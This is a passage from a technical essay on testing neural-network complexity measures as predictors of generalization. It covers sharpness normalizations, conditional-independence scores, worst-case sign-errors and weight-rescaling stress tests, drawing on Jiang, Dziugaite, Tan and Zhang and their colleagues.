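| Worst direction, scaled to each weight | −0.541 | −0.059 | 0.516 |
| Random noise, same size for all weights | 0.066 | 0.360 | 0.346 |
| Random noise, scaled to each weight | 0.052 or −0.134 | 0.284 or −0.126 | 0.315 |

The main text compares two versions of sharpness, with Psi of 0.398 and 0.516, but scaling doesn't account for the whole 0.118 difference because the second version also drops the distance. Dropping the distance alone raises Psi from 0.398 to 0.406, and scaling then raises it to 0.516. For the random-noise (PAC-Bayes) measure, the same two steps lower Psi from 0.360 to 0.346 and then to 0.315, but raise overall tau from 0.293 to 0.303 and then to 0.365. Whether scaling helps this measure therefore depends on the statistic. It also depends on the data, since scaling raised the measure's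 Psi from 0.309 to 0.336 on house numbers.

The scaled version of the full sharpness bound does so much worse because it follows the theory in adding up one term per weight. A larger network therefore gets a higher score almost regardless of how sharp it is. The scaled bound's correlations with the gap when depth and width vary, −0.909 and −0.171, are exactly those of the number of weights. A researcher who reports that "magnitude-aware sharpness" predicts generalization could therefore mean a measure with a Psi of 0.516 or one with a Psi of −0.541.

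Two cells have two values because Jiang and colleagues' tables disagree. The first value comes from a single run of the sweep and the second from an average over five runs. Psi varied by only about 0.006 between runs, so chance can't explain the difference. The five-run table lists a measure with a Psi of 0.288 under a different name, so the two tables probably use one name for two formulas. The inverse margin's Psi is also inconsistent. It is 0.121 in the main results and −0.121 in the appendix, where every individual correlation also has the opposite sign.

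Even when the formula is fully specified, researchers must still choose how to search for α. Jiang and colleagues find the worst direction by repeatedly adjusting the weights to increase the loss. This works poorly on a fully trained network, whose loss hardly changes near the final weights, so they add random noise first. A search that stops too early overestimates α and makes the network look flatter than it is. If searches fail more often for some kinds of network, such as deeper ones, part of the measure's correlation with generalization comes from the search.

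### Dividing by the margin

A network's margin on an example is its output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. Many theoretical bounds divide a norm of the weights by the margin because the norm can change without affecting the predictions. For example, multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every output ten times larger but changes no predicted label. The squared norm of that layer and the squared margin both grow a hundredfold, so their ratio stays the same.

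*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a support vector machine, a linear classifier. Its training rule picks the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The classifier's decisions depend only on the vector's direction, so doubling the weights after training would double the vector's length without changing the test error. There is still a valid bound on the error that includes the length, because the training rule ties the length to the distance between the data and the decision boundary. The length is informative only while the margin is fixed, and dividing the length by the margin removes that condition.

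Dividing by the margin made little difference in Jiang and colleagues' pool of networks. It changed the Psi of the product of the layers' spectral norms from −0.482 to −0.456, and that of the product of their Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of squared weights) from 0.117 to 0.130. This is partly because they trained every network to nearly the same loss. A training loss of 0.01 corresponds to a typical margin of about 4.6 if only one rival class matters, so stopping at that loss keeps the margins fairly similar. If researchers instead trained each network for a fixed number of passes through the data, margins would vary more and the division could reorder many networks.

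The margin also needs an estimator, because a network has one margin for each training example. The theory uses the smallest margin, which a single mislabelled image can determine. Jiang and colleagues use the 10th percentile, and Dziugaite and colleagues follow them.

It is unclear whether the division helps for the path norm. Psi rises from 0.280 to 0.305 in the appendix table for a single run, but falls from 0.298 to 0.275 in the five-run averages. When Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the decrease was much larger, from 0.345 to 0.217.

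### Dividing by the sample size

Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks on 6,250, 12,500, 25,000 or 50,000 images, whereas Jiang and colleagues kept the number fixed. To make the measures comparable, they replaced each measure C with

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m}},$$

where m is the number of training images. Theory supports this factor, since many bounds say that test error exceeds training error by at most a term of this form. In a pool with a fixed m, the factor doesn't change any ranking.

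When the sample size m varies, dividing by m helps almost any measure, because more data usually means a smaller generalization gap and the division lowers the score as m grows. The number of weights, for example, doesn't depend on the data, but after the division it correctly predicts that more data will reduce the gap. A measure C predicts the wrong direction only if it more than doubles each time the data double.

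Suppose a pool has equally many networks at each of the four training-set sizes, more data always gives a smaller gap, and C is a random number between 1 and 2. The divided score then correctly orders every pair of networks trained on different amounts of data, and orders every other pair at random. About three quarters of the pairs differ in the amount of data, so tau is about 0.75 even though C contains no information about the networks.

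The 1/√m factor doesn't guarantee that a measure falls as the data grow, because C can itself grow with more data, as Dziugaite and colleagues point out. Some measures based on Frobenius norms rose with the amount of data even after division by √m, mostly in small, shallow networks. The factor is therefore a fair part of a theory that predicts test error. But a researcher who claims that *simplicity* explains why more data helps should compare her measure with 1/√m alone, or check that the undivided measure also falls as the data grow.

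Dziugaite and colleagues also take the logarithm of some measures to avoid numerical problems. As they note, this can't affect a ranking, but it can affect their second experiment, where they predict the size of the gap as a linear function of the measure. A measure proportional to the gap is no longer proportional to it after taking the logarithm.

### When theory justifies a normalization

The best reason for a normalization is a symmetry, meaning a change to the weights that leaves the function unchanged and so should leave the measure unchanged. Dividing by the margin makes the measure invariant to rescalings of the weights that preserve the predicted labels. Scaling the perturbation to the size of each weight makes it invariant to the rescaling of ReLU units, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that Jiang and colleagues add, because the allowed perturbations change by the same factors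 as the weights. They also merge batch normalization, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals, into the neighbouring weights before computing any measure, because sharpness is otherwise easy to manipulate by rewriting the weights.

A symmetry holds whatever the correlation turns out to be, so a researcher who scales perturbations because of it should scale them for both the worst direction and random noise, even though this lowers Psi from 0.346 to 0.315 for random noise. If she scales them only for the worst direction, she is choosing by results, even though she can cite the symmetry to justify that choice.

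Symmetry also leaves some choices open. The plain product of the layers' squared norms and the version rescaled for depth, which had opposite overall correlations with the gap, both stay the same when one layer's weights grow by some factor and another's shrink by it. To get the rescaled version, one evens out the layers until all have the same norm and then adds up the squares:

$$d\left(\prod_{i=1}^{d} \lVert W_i \rVert^2\right)^{1/d},$$

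where d is the number of layers. Two layers with a squared norm of 100 each have a product of 10,000 and a rescaled sum of 200. Eight layers with a squared norm of 10 each have a product of 100 million and a rescaled sum of 80. The deeper network is far more complex by the product and simpler by the sum, and no symmetry favours either. Jiang and colleagues introduced the sum because the product almost inevitably grows with depth. That is a reason to try it, but the gain in Psi, from 0.117 to 0.378, comes entirely from depth, like the gain in tau.

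They were open about choosing the reference point for the spectral bound by correlation. The theorem behind the bound allows either the initial weights or zero. They used zero because the norm measured from zero had correlated better with the gap than the distance from the initial weights, and this moved the bound's Psi from −0.508 to −0.434. The choice does little harm to their conclusion that the bound fails, because the bound failed even with the more favourable reference point. It would have weakened a claim that the bound succeeded.

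## Conditional-independence tests

Psi reduces confounding by settings such as depth but does not remove it. A conditional-independence test addresses confounding more directly by checking whether the measure still carries information about the gap once the settings are known. If it doesn't, the settings account for the whole correlation.

### Two causal graphs

Jiang and colleagues describe two ways a complexity measure can correlate with the generalization gap. In the first, depth changes the measure, which changes the gap (depth → complexity → gap). In the second, depth changes both, but the measure has no effect on the gap (complexity ← depth → gap).

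Both graphs produce a correlation across the pool. Among networks of the same depth, complexity still varies, for example because of width or the random seed, but the gap varies with it only in the first graph.

The test comes from the Inductive Causation algorithm, which Verma and Pearl published in 1991. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link between any two that are independent given some set of the others. Jiang and colleagues test only the link between the measure and the gap.

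### The test step by step

For each pair of networks a and b, the test sets V_μ to +1 if a has the higher complexity score and −1 if b does, and sets V_g the same way using their generalization gaps. The mutual information between V_μ and V_g is the number of bits by which knowing one sign reduces uncertainty about the other. It is 0 if the signs are independent and 1 if each sign determines the other and both values are equally common.

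The researcher then picks a set S of settings, sorts the pairs by the values of those settings, and computes the mutual information separately for each combination of values. The average is the conditional mutual information,

$$I(V_\mu; V_g \mid U_S) = \sum_{U_S} p(U_S) \sum_{V_\mu, V_g} p(V_\mu, V_g \mid U_S)\, \log_2 \frac{p(V_\mu, V_g \mid U_S)}{p(V_\mu \mid U_S)\, p(V_g \mid U_S)},$$

where U_S stands for the values of the settings in S. This can't exceed the uncertainty about V_g that remains once the settings are known, which is the conditional entropy H(V_g | U_S). Dividing by the conditional entropy gives a share between 0 and 1.

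Finally, she repeats the calculation for no settings, for each single setting and for each pair of settings. With seven settings that makes 29 sets, and she keeps the smallest result:

$$K(\mu) = \min_{|S| \le 2} \frac{I(V_\mu; V_g \mid U_S)}{H(V_g \mid U_S)}.$$

A measure gets a high K only if no set of up to two settings explains away its relation with the gap.

Here is a pool of eight networks with a score that depends on depth and is otherwise arbitrary:

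| Network | Blocks of layers | Complexity score | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 3 points |
| B | 8 | 2 | 5 points |
| C | 8 | 3 | 2 points |
| D | 8 | 4 | 4 points |
| E | 2 | 5 | 8 points |
| F | 2 | 6 | 6 points |
| G | 2 | 7 | 9 points |
| H | 2 | 8 | 7 points |

The eight networks make 28 pairs:

| Pairs | Score and gap agree | Score and gap disagree | Mutual information |
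|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 22 | 6 | 0.25 bits |
| Both networks have 8 blocks | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both networks have 2 blocks | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If each pair counts once in each order, the mutual information is one bit minus the binary entropy of the share of pairs that the score and the gap order the same way, which is 22/28 here. The score looks useful over the whole pool, with a tau of 0.57, but among networks of equal depth it predicts the order of the gaps no better than chance. In the other 16 pairs the depths differ and the shallower network always has the larger gap, so the score adds no information once the depths are known.

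When the test conditions on no settings, the mutual information depends only on the absolute value of τ, because the share of agreeing pairs is (1 + τ)/2. For example, the spectral bound's τ of −0.537 gives 0.219 bits, and Jiang and colleagues report 0.2188. The test therefore adds information beyond τ only when it conditions on settings.

### What the measures scored

The table shows the lowest information for each number of known settings, on the same 2,187 networks that Jiang and colleagues used for Psi. The smallest number in each row is the measure's final score.

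| Measure | No setting known | One setting known | Two settings known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Number of weights | 0.0200 | 0.0036 | 0.0000 |
| Path norm | 0.1030 | 0.0261 | 0.0240 |
| Input gradient norm | 0.1042 | 0.0623 | 0.0426 |
| Spectral bound, distance from zero | 0.2188 | 0.0671 | 0.0359 |
| Spectral bound, distance from initial weights | 0.2539 | 0.0980 | 0.0559 |
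| Sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.1741 | 0.1145 | 0.0544 |
| True gap plus random error of about 5 points | 0.1515 | 0.0980 | 0.0503 |
| True gap plus random error of about 2 points | 0.4130 | 0.2987 | 0.1637 |

The path norm loses three quarters of its information once depth is known. Before conditioning, it scores barely higher than a measure that records only depth, which has a tau of 0.362, corresponding to about 0.10 bits. Scaled sharpness keeps two thirds of its information whichever single setting is known. It scores 0.0544 on this test, slightly above the 0.0503 of the noisy oracle whose error is 5 points. On Psi, however, Jiang and colleagues compared sharpness with the oracle whose error is 2 points, which scores three times as high as sharpness on this test. The choice of baseline therefore affects how impressive the result looks.

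The published summary columns also seem to omit the division by conditional entropy that the definition requires. With depth known, the path norm's information is 0.0315 after division, and the conditional entropy is 0.8308. Their product is 0.0262, almost exactly the 0.0261 listed as the path norm's minimum over single settings, and the same holds for other measures. Dividing could change the order of measures with scores as close as 0.0559 and 0.0544, since the set of settings that gives the minimum may differ between them.

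### The test ignores direction

Mutual information is the same whether a measure and the generalization gap agree on the order of 22 of 28 pairs or disagree on 22 of 28. This is why the spectral bound, which correlates negatively with the gap, scores higher than the path norm. The version of the bound measured from the initial weights correlates even more negatively and has the highest score in the appendix table, while scaled sharpness has the highest score in the main text of Jiang and colleagues.

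As Jiang and colleagues explain, the spectral bound is still informative about generalization, and someone who wants to predict the generalization gap can reverse the ranking. But a researcher who claims that simpler networks generalize better can't use a high score as support without checking the sign. She could state the expected direction in advance and report the average tau within the groups of networks alongside the mutual information.

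Among the measures with a positive overall tau, the input gradient norm ranks second, after scaled sharpness. This ranking matters for simplicity claims because the input gradient norm is the closest of these measures to function complexity. But its correlation with the gap does not have a consistent sign. On the house-number photographs, the correlation was 0.63 when dropout varied and −0.23 when the learning rate varied.

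### What a high score can and cannot show

The original algorithm keeps a link unless conditioning on some set of settings brings the mutual information to zero. Nearly every measure passes, since 35 of the 39 in the appendix score at least 0.0013, compared with 0.0001 for random scores. Researchers therefore have to judge measures by the size of the score, and there is no agreed threshold.

A score of 0.05 means that the measure removes about 5% of the remaining uncertainty about which generalization gap is larger, not that there is a 5% probability of causation. Some papers overstate what the score shows. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes it as indicating how likely a measure is to explain the gap. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which applies the test to a measure of how well networks survive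 the removal of weights, presents it as showing whether networks generalize *because of* the measure's value.

A high score does not establish that a measure causes generalization. The noisy oracle, which is the generalization gap with random error added, scores well under any conditioning set but can't be what makes a network generalize. The hypothetical researcher's class-grouped labels would also score well without being a cause, because they partly count test errors even among networks with identical settings.

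The test also assumes, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, that the settings affect generalization only by changing some measure. If dropout helps in a way that no candidate measure captures, a measure that merely responds to dropout can look like a cause unless the conditioning set includes dropout.

Conditioning on two settings is often not enough to prevent this. Suppose a sweep has three on/off settings, which reduce the gap by 1, 2 and 4 points. A score that adds up these reductions, with a minus sign, contains no information about the trained network. Yet when any two settings are known, the third can still vary, and the score orders the remaining networks perfectly, so its K is 1, the highest possible value. Dziugaite and colleagues make the general objection that if more than two settings act as confounds, the test can find information that has nothing to do with causation.

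Conditioning on all the settings at once would leave no pairs to compare when there is only one network per combination of settings. Jiang and colleagues condition on at most two at a time to save computation. A researcher could condition on more, as *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) does with depth, learning rate and batch size for one type of network. Each added setting makes the groups smaller and the estimates noisier, so the researcher must also choose how many to condition on, and might change that number after seeing the scores.

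The researcher also chooses which variables count as settings. The seven settings exclude the training loss, which still varied slightly between networks. The test therefore does not condition on this variation, although measures such as margins and sharpness may reflect it.

The test can also reject a real mechanism. Suppose depth improves generalization entirely by making functions simpler, and networks of the same depth all have the same complexity. Complexity would then add no information about generalization once depth is known, as in the second graph. A low score therefore counts against a measure only if the measure still varies noticeably among networks with the same settings.

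### A high Psi that does not survive

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, used a conditional-independence test to check a measure that had looked promising. The measure is the fractal dimension of the path that a network's weights take during 5,000 extra training steps after the network has fitted its data. It describes roughly how jagged and space-filling the path is, so it concerns the weights and not the function the network computes. One version uses distances between weights, and the other uses differences in loss.

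Tan and colleagues trained networks with every combination of six learning rates and six batch sizes. For a seven-layer network on handwritten digits, the two versions had a Psi of 0.88 and 0.90. But the learning rate divided by the batch size, which a researcher knows before training, had a Psi of −0.91. When they ran Jiang and colleagues' test, both versions were conditionally independent of the gap on this dataset.

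Tan and colleagues also used partial correlation, which means predicting both the measure and the gap from the learning rate, then correlating the prediction errors. They did this separately for each batch size and estimated p-values by shuffling the data. For most batch sizes, the learning rate could explain the relation between the distance-based version of the measure and the gap. This happened less often for the loss-based version, which they suggest may be the better measure. A researcher who favoured the loss-based version could therefore report the partial correlations and leave out the other test.

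A high p-value is also weak evidence that the settings explain a correlation, because a test on a small sample can miss a real relation. Six learning rates per batch size give few networks to test unless repeated runs add more.

### Choosing the best score brings selection back

A researcher who runs the test on 20 measures and reports the one with the highest score has the same selection problem as with tau. Conditioning can make the problem worse, because the groups are smaller than the pool. Suppose there are 27 networks, nine at each of three depths. Within a group of nine, the tau of a useless measure has a standard deviation of 0.27. Information can't be negative, so a chance correlation in either direction raises the score. Once depth is known, a useless measure scores about 0.05 bits on average, and the best of 20 independent ones scores about 0.16. For comparison, scaled sharpness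 scored 0.14 with depth known in the pool of 2,187. Taking the minimum over several conditioning sets lowers these scores, but the luckiest measure still has an advantage.

As with tau, a large pool removes the effect of chance but not the confounds. The measure that best reflects several settings at once will tend to score highest, because the test conditions on only two. The chosen measure therefore needs the same confirmation on new networks with different settings.

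### Changing the complexity instead

Conditioning uses the variation a sweep happens to produce. A researcher can also change complexity directly and check whether generalization changes with it. The most common method is to add the complexity measure to the training loss as a penalty, so that training favours networks with low complexity.

Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on penalties. First, a penalty can make training harder, and if training then fails to reduce the measure, the experiment doesn't test the measure's effect. Second, SGD may already favour networks that are simple by this measure, and that preference can't be turned off, so a penalty that has no effect might only duplicate what SGD does. Both problems mainly affect negative results.

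Positive results have a different problem, because an intervention on complexity can change other things too. Zhang and colleagues' polynomial fit is differentiable, so they could penalize the high-degree parts of the learned function directly, and this raised accuracy. The penalty acts on the function, so changing the weights without changing the function can't reduce it. But the penalty could also slow down fitting or shrink the network's outputs, and either might raise accuracy on its own. A stronger design would compare this penalty with one of similar strength on something unrelated to simplicity, and use a second complexity measure to check that the functions became simpler.

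Other researchers change the network's design. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* describes earlier work in which networks with a stronger built-in preference for simplicity did better on image tasks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found the opposite on some tasks, where activation functions learned for the particular dataset beat ReLU by producing more complex functions. Together these results fit the theory that simplicity helps only to the extent that the target is simple. However, the second paper trained its activation functions to generalize well, and the added complexity was a side effect, so the experiment did not change complexity alone.

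For some weight-based measures, a cleaner intervention is to change the measure without changing the classifier's predictions. In an example from Dziugaite and colleagues, doubling the length of a support vector machine's weight vector after training leaves every prediction the same, so the length can't be a cause of the error.

Dziugaite and colleagues do not dismiss measures that fail this intervention, since they may still predict well over a useful range of conditions. The best explanation depends on the range. For example, if a linear classifier has far more examples than input dimensions, the number of dimensions alone explains why it generalizes. If it generalizes equally well as the number of dimensions increases, that explanation fails, and one based on the distance between the data and the decision boundary can replace it.

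This intervention cannot be used on function complexity. Any measure computed only from predicted labels stays the same when the labels do, so it can't fail the test, and passing is no evidence for it. To change the measure's value, a researcher has to change the function, which may change the error for other reasons.

A researcher can also change the initial weights. Tan and colleagues started some networks from deliberately bad weights, which made them generalize worse. For some architectures and datasets, neither of the two fractal dimensions they measured was higher for these networks than for the others. An equivalent experiment on simplicity would test whether the networks that generalize badly compute more complex functions.

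### A design for function complexity

A test of the claim that simpler functions generalize better could condition on every setting if it used several random seeds per combination of settings. In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, which describes a contest that used a similar score, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) point out that a good measure should also rank networks that differ only in their seeds.

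The design would go as follows:

1. Fix the measure, its estimator and the expected direction before training the networks. Compute the measure on separate images that play no part in estimating the gap, so that it can't count the same test errors.
2. Train perhaps ten networks for each combination of settings, stop them all at the same training loss, and record the small differences that remain.
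3. Compute tau between complexity and gap within each combination, and average the results. To get a p-value, shuffle the complexity scores within combinations many times and see how often the average tau comes out as high.
4. Use a large test set. With 10,000 test images, an error rate of 15% has a standard error of about 0.36 points, which may be as large as the real differences between seeds.
5. Check whether the settings still predict the gap among networks of similar complexity.

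The last step covers the case where depth works through simplicity. If the settings affect the gap only through complexity, then depth should not help predict the gap once complexity is known. A precise measure of the true mechanism would pass both this check and the comparison between seeds. A noisy measure would partly fail this check even if the theory were right, so the size of the remaining effect matters more than whether it is exactly zero.

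No published study appears to have run this design for Lempel-Ziv complexity, frequency or effective degree. The closest work tests measures of how a network responds to changed inputs, such as Jiang and colleagues' input gradient norm and the measures in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* of how accuracy falls as the inputs change. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) uses the conditional score for input margins, the distances from examples to the decision boundary. These results are stronger evidence than plain correlations that generalization is linked to low sensitivity to the input, but the score does not show the direction of the link.

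Existing experiments could supply some of the missing data. Jiang and colleagues trained their whole grid five times, which gives ten pairs of networks with identical settings for nearly every combination. If there were no relation, the average tau within combinations would have a standard deviation of about 0.01, so even a weak relation would be detectable. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their 27 configurations from three random starts, but averaged the results before computing correlations. Without the averaging, the same networks would give a test statistic with a standard deviation of about 0.12, which could detect a fairly strong relation between effective degree and the gap.

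## Worst-case tests across hyperparameter sweeps

Psi and the conditional-independence score both average over networks at some stage, so a measure can do well on them and still get part of the sweep completely wrong. Dziugaite and colleagues judge a measure by its worst result instead. They argue that a theory of generalization should hold over a range of conditions, so always predicting the wrong direction under one of them counts against it, however many others it gets right.

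### The sign-error

Dziugaite and colleagues compare pairs of networks that differ in one setting, such as depth, and in their random seeds. If the two networks have complexity scores C and C′ and generalization gaps G and G′, the measure's *sign-error* for that change of setting is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[1 - \operatorname{sgn}(G' - G)\cdot\operatorname{sgn}(C' - C)\big],$$

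where sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero, and the average 𝔼 runs over the seeds. The bracket is 0 when score and gap order the two networks the same way and 2 when they order them oppositely. The sign-error is therefore the share of pairs that the measure gets wrong, with ties counting as half. A perfect measure has a sign-error of 0, a coin flip 0.5, and a measure that is always wrong 1. Without ties it equals (1 − τ)/2, so it is Kendall's tau on another scale.

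The *robust sign-error* is the highest sign-error over all the changes of setting in a study, while Psi corresponds to the average. The two can favour different measures:

| Change of setting | Sign-error of measure A | Sign-error of measure B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 blocks of layers | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 to 4 blocks of layers | 0 | 0.3 |
| Higher learning rate | 0 | 0.3 |
| Greater width | 0 | 0.3 |
| More training images | 1 | 0.3 |
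| Average | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Worst | 1 | 0.3 |

Someone who always trains on the same number of images should use A. But a theory based on A wrongly predicts the effect of more training data, and the average of 0.2 doesn't show this.

A useless measure will rarely pass a worst-case test by luck. If its score is equally likely to rise or fall at each change of setting, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten independent changes all right. Among 144 such measures, the chance that at least one does so is 13%, or about 0.01% with 20 changes. A researcher who picks the best of many specifications by robust sign-error therefore gains little from chance.

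Worst-case tests do not rule out confounding. A measure that only adds up the settings, like the one that could get a perfect conditional-independence score, has a robust sign-error of 0 if each setting moves the gap in the same direction throughout the sweep. A measure that determined the gap by itself would also have an error of 0, so a higher error is evidence against a causal claim, but an error of 0 does not establish one. Dziugaite and colleagues say they do not seek to identify causes.

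### 10,000 networks and a noise filter

They trained networks with every combination of five learning rates, five depths (two to six blocks of three layers), five widths, four training-set sizes and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. With ten seeds for each of the 1,000 settings, this gave 10,000 networks. All used SGD with momentum, without dropout or weight decay. They removed 300 networks that did not reach a training loss of 0.01 and a training accuracy above 99%.

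For each change of setting, ten seeds are compared with ten seeds, giving 100 pairs of networks. Dziugaite and colleagues report 1.6 million comparisons, which matches the total from counting every change in both directions (from two blocks to three and from three to two). The sign-error is the same both ways, so there are about 800,000 distinct comparisons across 8,000 changes of setting. They evaluated 24 measures adapted from Jiang and colleagues' list, each divided by the sample size as described earlier. Most are computed from the weights, and none is Lempel-Ziv complexity, sensitivity or a Fourier measure.

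They estimated each gap on 10,000 test images, so a small difference between two networks may be noise. If ε is half the observed difference and m is the number of test images, the observed order is the true one with probability at least

$$\left(1 - 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}\right)^2.$$

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to fall from its true value. They kept a pair only if the expression exceeded 0.5, and gave more weight to larger differences. With 10,000 images, the cutoff is a difference of about 2 percentage points. The inequality is very cautious, so a 50% guarantee is stricter than it sounds. At an error rate of 15%, the difference between two networks has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so 2 points is nearly four standard errors. They also dropped any change of setting whose 100 pairs carried less information than about 12 equally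 weighted ones.

The filter left only 328 of 4,000 changes of width, or 164 of 2,000 if each counts once, because all the networks were so large that width barely affected the gap. Without the filter, many measures had higher average sign-errors, but their worst sign-errors hardly changed. The strict cutoff makes the remaining failures credible, but it excludes real differences of one point, which would matter to a practitioner choosing between two networks.

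### Where the measures failed

All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that each predicted the wrong direction with every seed for at least one change of setting. Chance is unlikely to explain this for all 24. If a measure's scores did not differ systematically between two settings, the probability that all ten scores on one side would exceed all ten on the other, in the wrong direction, would be 1 in 184,756. Such a result is more likely to occur by chance where the filter left few pairs.

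The failures were unevenly spread over the settings:

- *Training-set size.* Most measures correctly predicted that more data reduces the gap, apart from exceptions such as the Frobenius-norm measures mentioned earlier.
- *Learning rate.* Measures based on norms of the weights did better than the others.
- *Width.* Every measure had a robust sign-error close to 1 on the few comparisons that remained.
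- *Depth.* Every measure had a robust sign-error of 1, and many were wrong for most changes of depth. A few PAC-Bayes measures did better.

Dziugaite and colleagues looked more closely at one of these, sharpness under random noise scaled to each weight. It did well in comparisons of networks with three and four blocks, failed completely between four and five, and gave mixed results between three and six. No comparison between five and six blocks passed the noise filter. Nearly all its failures came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

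Jiang and colleagues found measures that predict the effect of depth on CIFAR-10 well, but in Dziugaite and colleagues' pool, no measure did much better than a coin flip on depth for that dataset, even on average. The worst-case standard therefore can't explain the disagreement. The studies differ in several other ways that might explain it. Jiang and colleagues' sweep included dropout, weight decay, three optimizers and networks of eight blocks, and they did not filter out noisy comparisons. Dziugaite and colleagues name such differences as possible causes but do not test them one at a time.

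A measure of function complexity that always falls with depth would look good only in pools of networks where the deeper ones generalized better.

Some findings held in both studies. The path norm and PAC-Bayes measures of sharpness did well on average, and measures based on spectral norms did badly.

### Whether one failure should disqualify a measure

One conference reviewer called Dziugaite and colleagues' standard "only poetically justified" by the idea that a theory is as strong as its weakest link. Another pointed out that the result depends on how finely the researchers divide the settings. Suppose a measure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at each change of setting, independently. It will probably never fail over 20 changes, but it will almost certainly fail at least once over 8,000.

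Dziugaite and colleagues argue that if the range of settings changes, the conclusion should change too, because the theory now has a different scope. This argument holds for a wider range but is weaker for a finer grid over the same range, where the scope is unchanged and the worst result cannot improve.

The method takes its minimum differently from Jiang and colleagues' conditional-independence test, which a third reviewer thought was nearly equivalent. Their test takes the minimum over which hyperparameters are known and averages over the values of those hyperparameters, so a measure that is informative at two depths and useless at a third can still get a fair score when depth is known. The sign-error treats the third depth separately.

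How much a single failure matters depends on the claim being tested. One failure in thousands hardly affects the claim that simpler functions tend to generalize better, because that claim allows exceptions. But a systematic failure on depth contradicts the claim that simplicity explains why deeper networks generalize better, though the problem may be the measure substituted for Kolmogorov complexity rather than the theory.

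For claims about tendencies, the other statistics that Dziugaite and colleagues report are more useful than the maximum. The 90th percentile of the sign-error, for example, is low if a measure does well on at least 90% of the changes. When they restricted the analysis to SVHN, every measure still had a robust sign-error of 1, but many had a 90th percentile much closer to 0, and the path norm made no errors on depth. They also traced failures to particular networks. For a PAC-Bayes bound that uses the distance from zero weights, only ten changes of depth had a sign-error above 0.01, all in very wide networks trained with small learning rates on 6,250 images.

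They then tried an easier test, which fixes only the change being made, such as going from two blocks to three, and averages over all the other settings. The worst sign-errors of several measures, including scaled sharpness and the path norm divided by the margin, fell well below 1. Their second experiment used each measure to predict the size of the gap, with a line chosen to minimize the worst error over the 1,000 settings. Many measures beat a constant prediction, so a robust sign-error of 1 does not mean a measure is uninformative.

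However, these narrower tests bring back the researcher's freedom, because she can choose the percentile, the datasets and the level of averaging. If she drops CIFAR-10 after seeing where the path norm fails, she can truthfully report that this measure predicts the effect of depth perfectly on the remaining datasets. The narrower claim needs either a test on new networks or a reason for the restriction that does not come from the results.

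The range of conditions can also sensibly be only so wide. *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* examines whether any bound on test error can be close to the true value for all learning algorithms and all data distributions when networks have more weights than they need. Dziugaite and colleagues demand less, saying that useful theories must have limited scope. But the scope can reasonably extend beyond test images that resemble the training images. *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID* (2026) evaluated more than 40 measures over 10,000 hyperparameter configurations, on data similar to the training data and on shifted data. The shift substantially changed how well many of the measures predicted generalization, while a smaller group stayed comparatively stable.

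### Different scores for the same performance

Dziugaite and colleagues test robustness by looking for cases where the generalization gap changes and the measure moves the wrong way, whereas Zhang and Louis look for cases where the measure changes a lot but the network's performance hardly changes.

For a 50-layer image classifier, ResNet-50, trained on Fashion-MNIST, the path norm was near 100,000 or near 0.1 depending on the optimizer, at similar test error. Their results for the same type of network on MNIST show the pattern in more detail:

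| Optimizer and stopping rule | Test error | Path norm | PAC-Bayes measure, distance from zero | Function-based bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, best loss | 2.2% | 2,980 | 15.4 | 10.1% |
| Adam, best loss | 1.6% | 0.173 | 4.5 | 10.1% |
| SGD, best accuracy | 2.5% | 2,973 | 15.1 | 10.1% |
| Adam, best accuracy | 1.4% | 0.022 | 4.4 | 10.1% |

The path norm changes by a factor of more than 10,000 while the error changes by about a point, so the norm's size clearly cannot predict how well a network will generalize. It still orders five of the six pairs of networks correctly, for a tau of 0.67, while the function-based bound gives all four networks the same value and cannot rank them. Four networks are weak evidence, but this example shows that a measure can fail this kind of stress test and still do reasonably well in a ranking study.

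The direction of a trend can also change with the training settings. Zhang and Louis replaced a growing share of the training labels with wrong ones, which makes the data harder to fit. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm lay between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as the corruption increased. At a learning rate of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose. The results at 0.1 support the expectation that harder data produces more complex networks, while those at 0.001 contradict it. When training continued after the network had fitted all its examples, several norms kept growing with Adam but stayed flat with SGD.

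The PAC-Bayes measure in the table varies less, but it barely distinguishes MNIST from CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder.

### Inflating the weights without changing the function

Zhang and Louis also deliberately change the weights without changing the function. Many networks contain normalization layers that cancel the scale of the weights, so multiplying all the weights by a constant c leaves every output unchanged. The gradient, which determines how training updates the weights, then shrinks by a factor of c, so the learning rate has to grow by a factor of c² to move the larger weights by the same proportion.

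Zhang and Louis extend a known result of this kind to whole training runs. They prove that for a suitable constant α slightly below 1, training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay gives the same function at every step as training with a learning rate that grows like α^(−2t) and a weight decay adjusted to match. At step t, the weights in the second run are α^(−t) times those in the first. With α = 0.9999, they are about 22,000 times as large after 100,000 steps.

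They then varied α for a normalized network trained on MNIST. The PAC-Bayes measures and path norms rose by many orders of magnitude, while the test error barely changed. This result is more decisive than the comparison of optimizers, because two optimizers may find different functions, whereas theory guarantees that changing α leaves the function the same. Any measure that grows this much with α is at least partly measuring weight scale.

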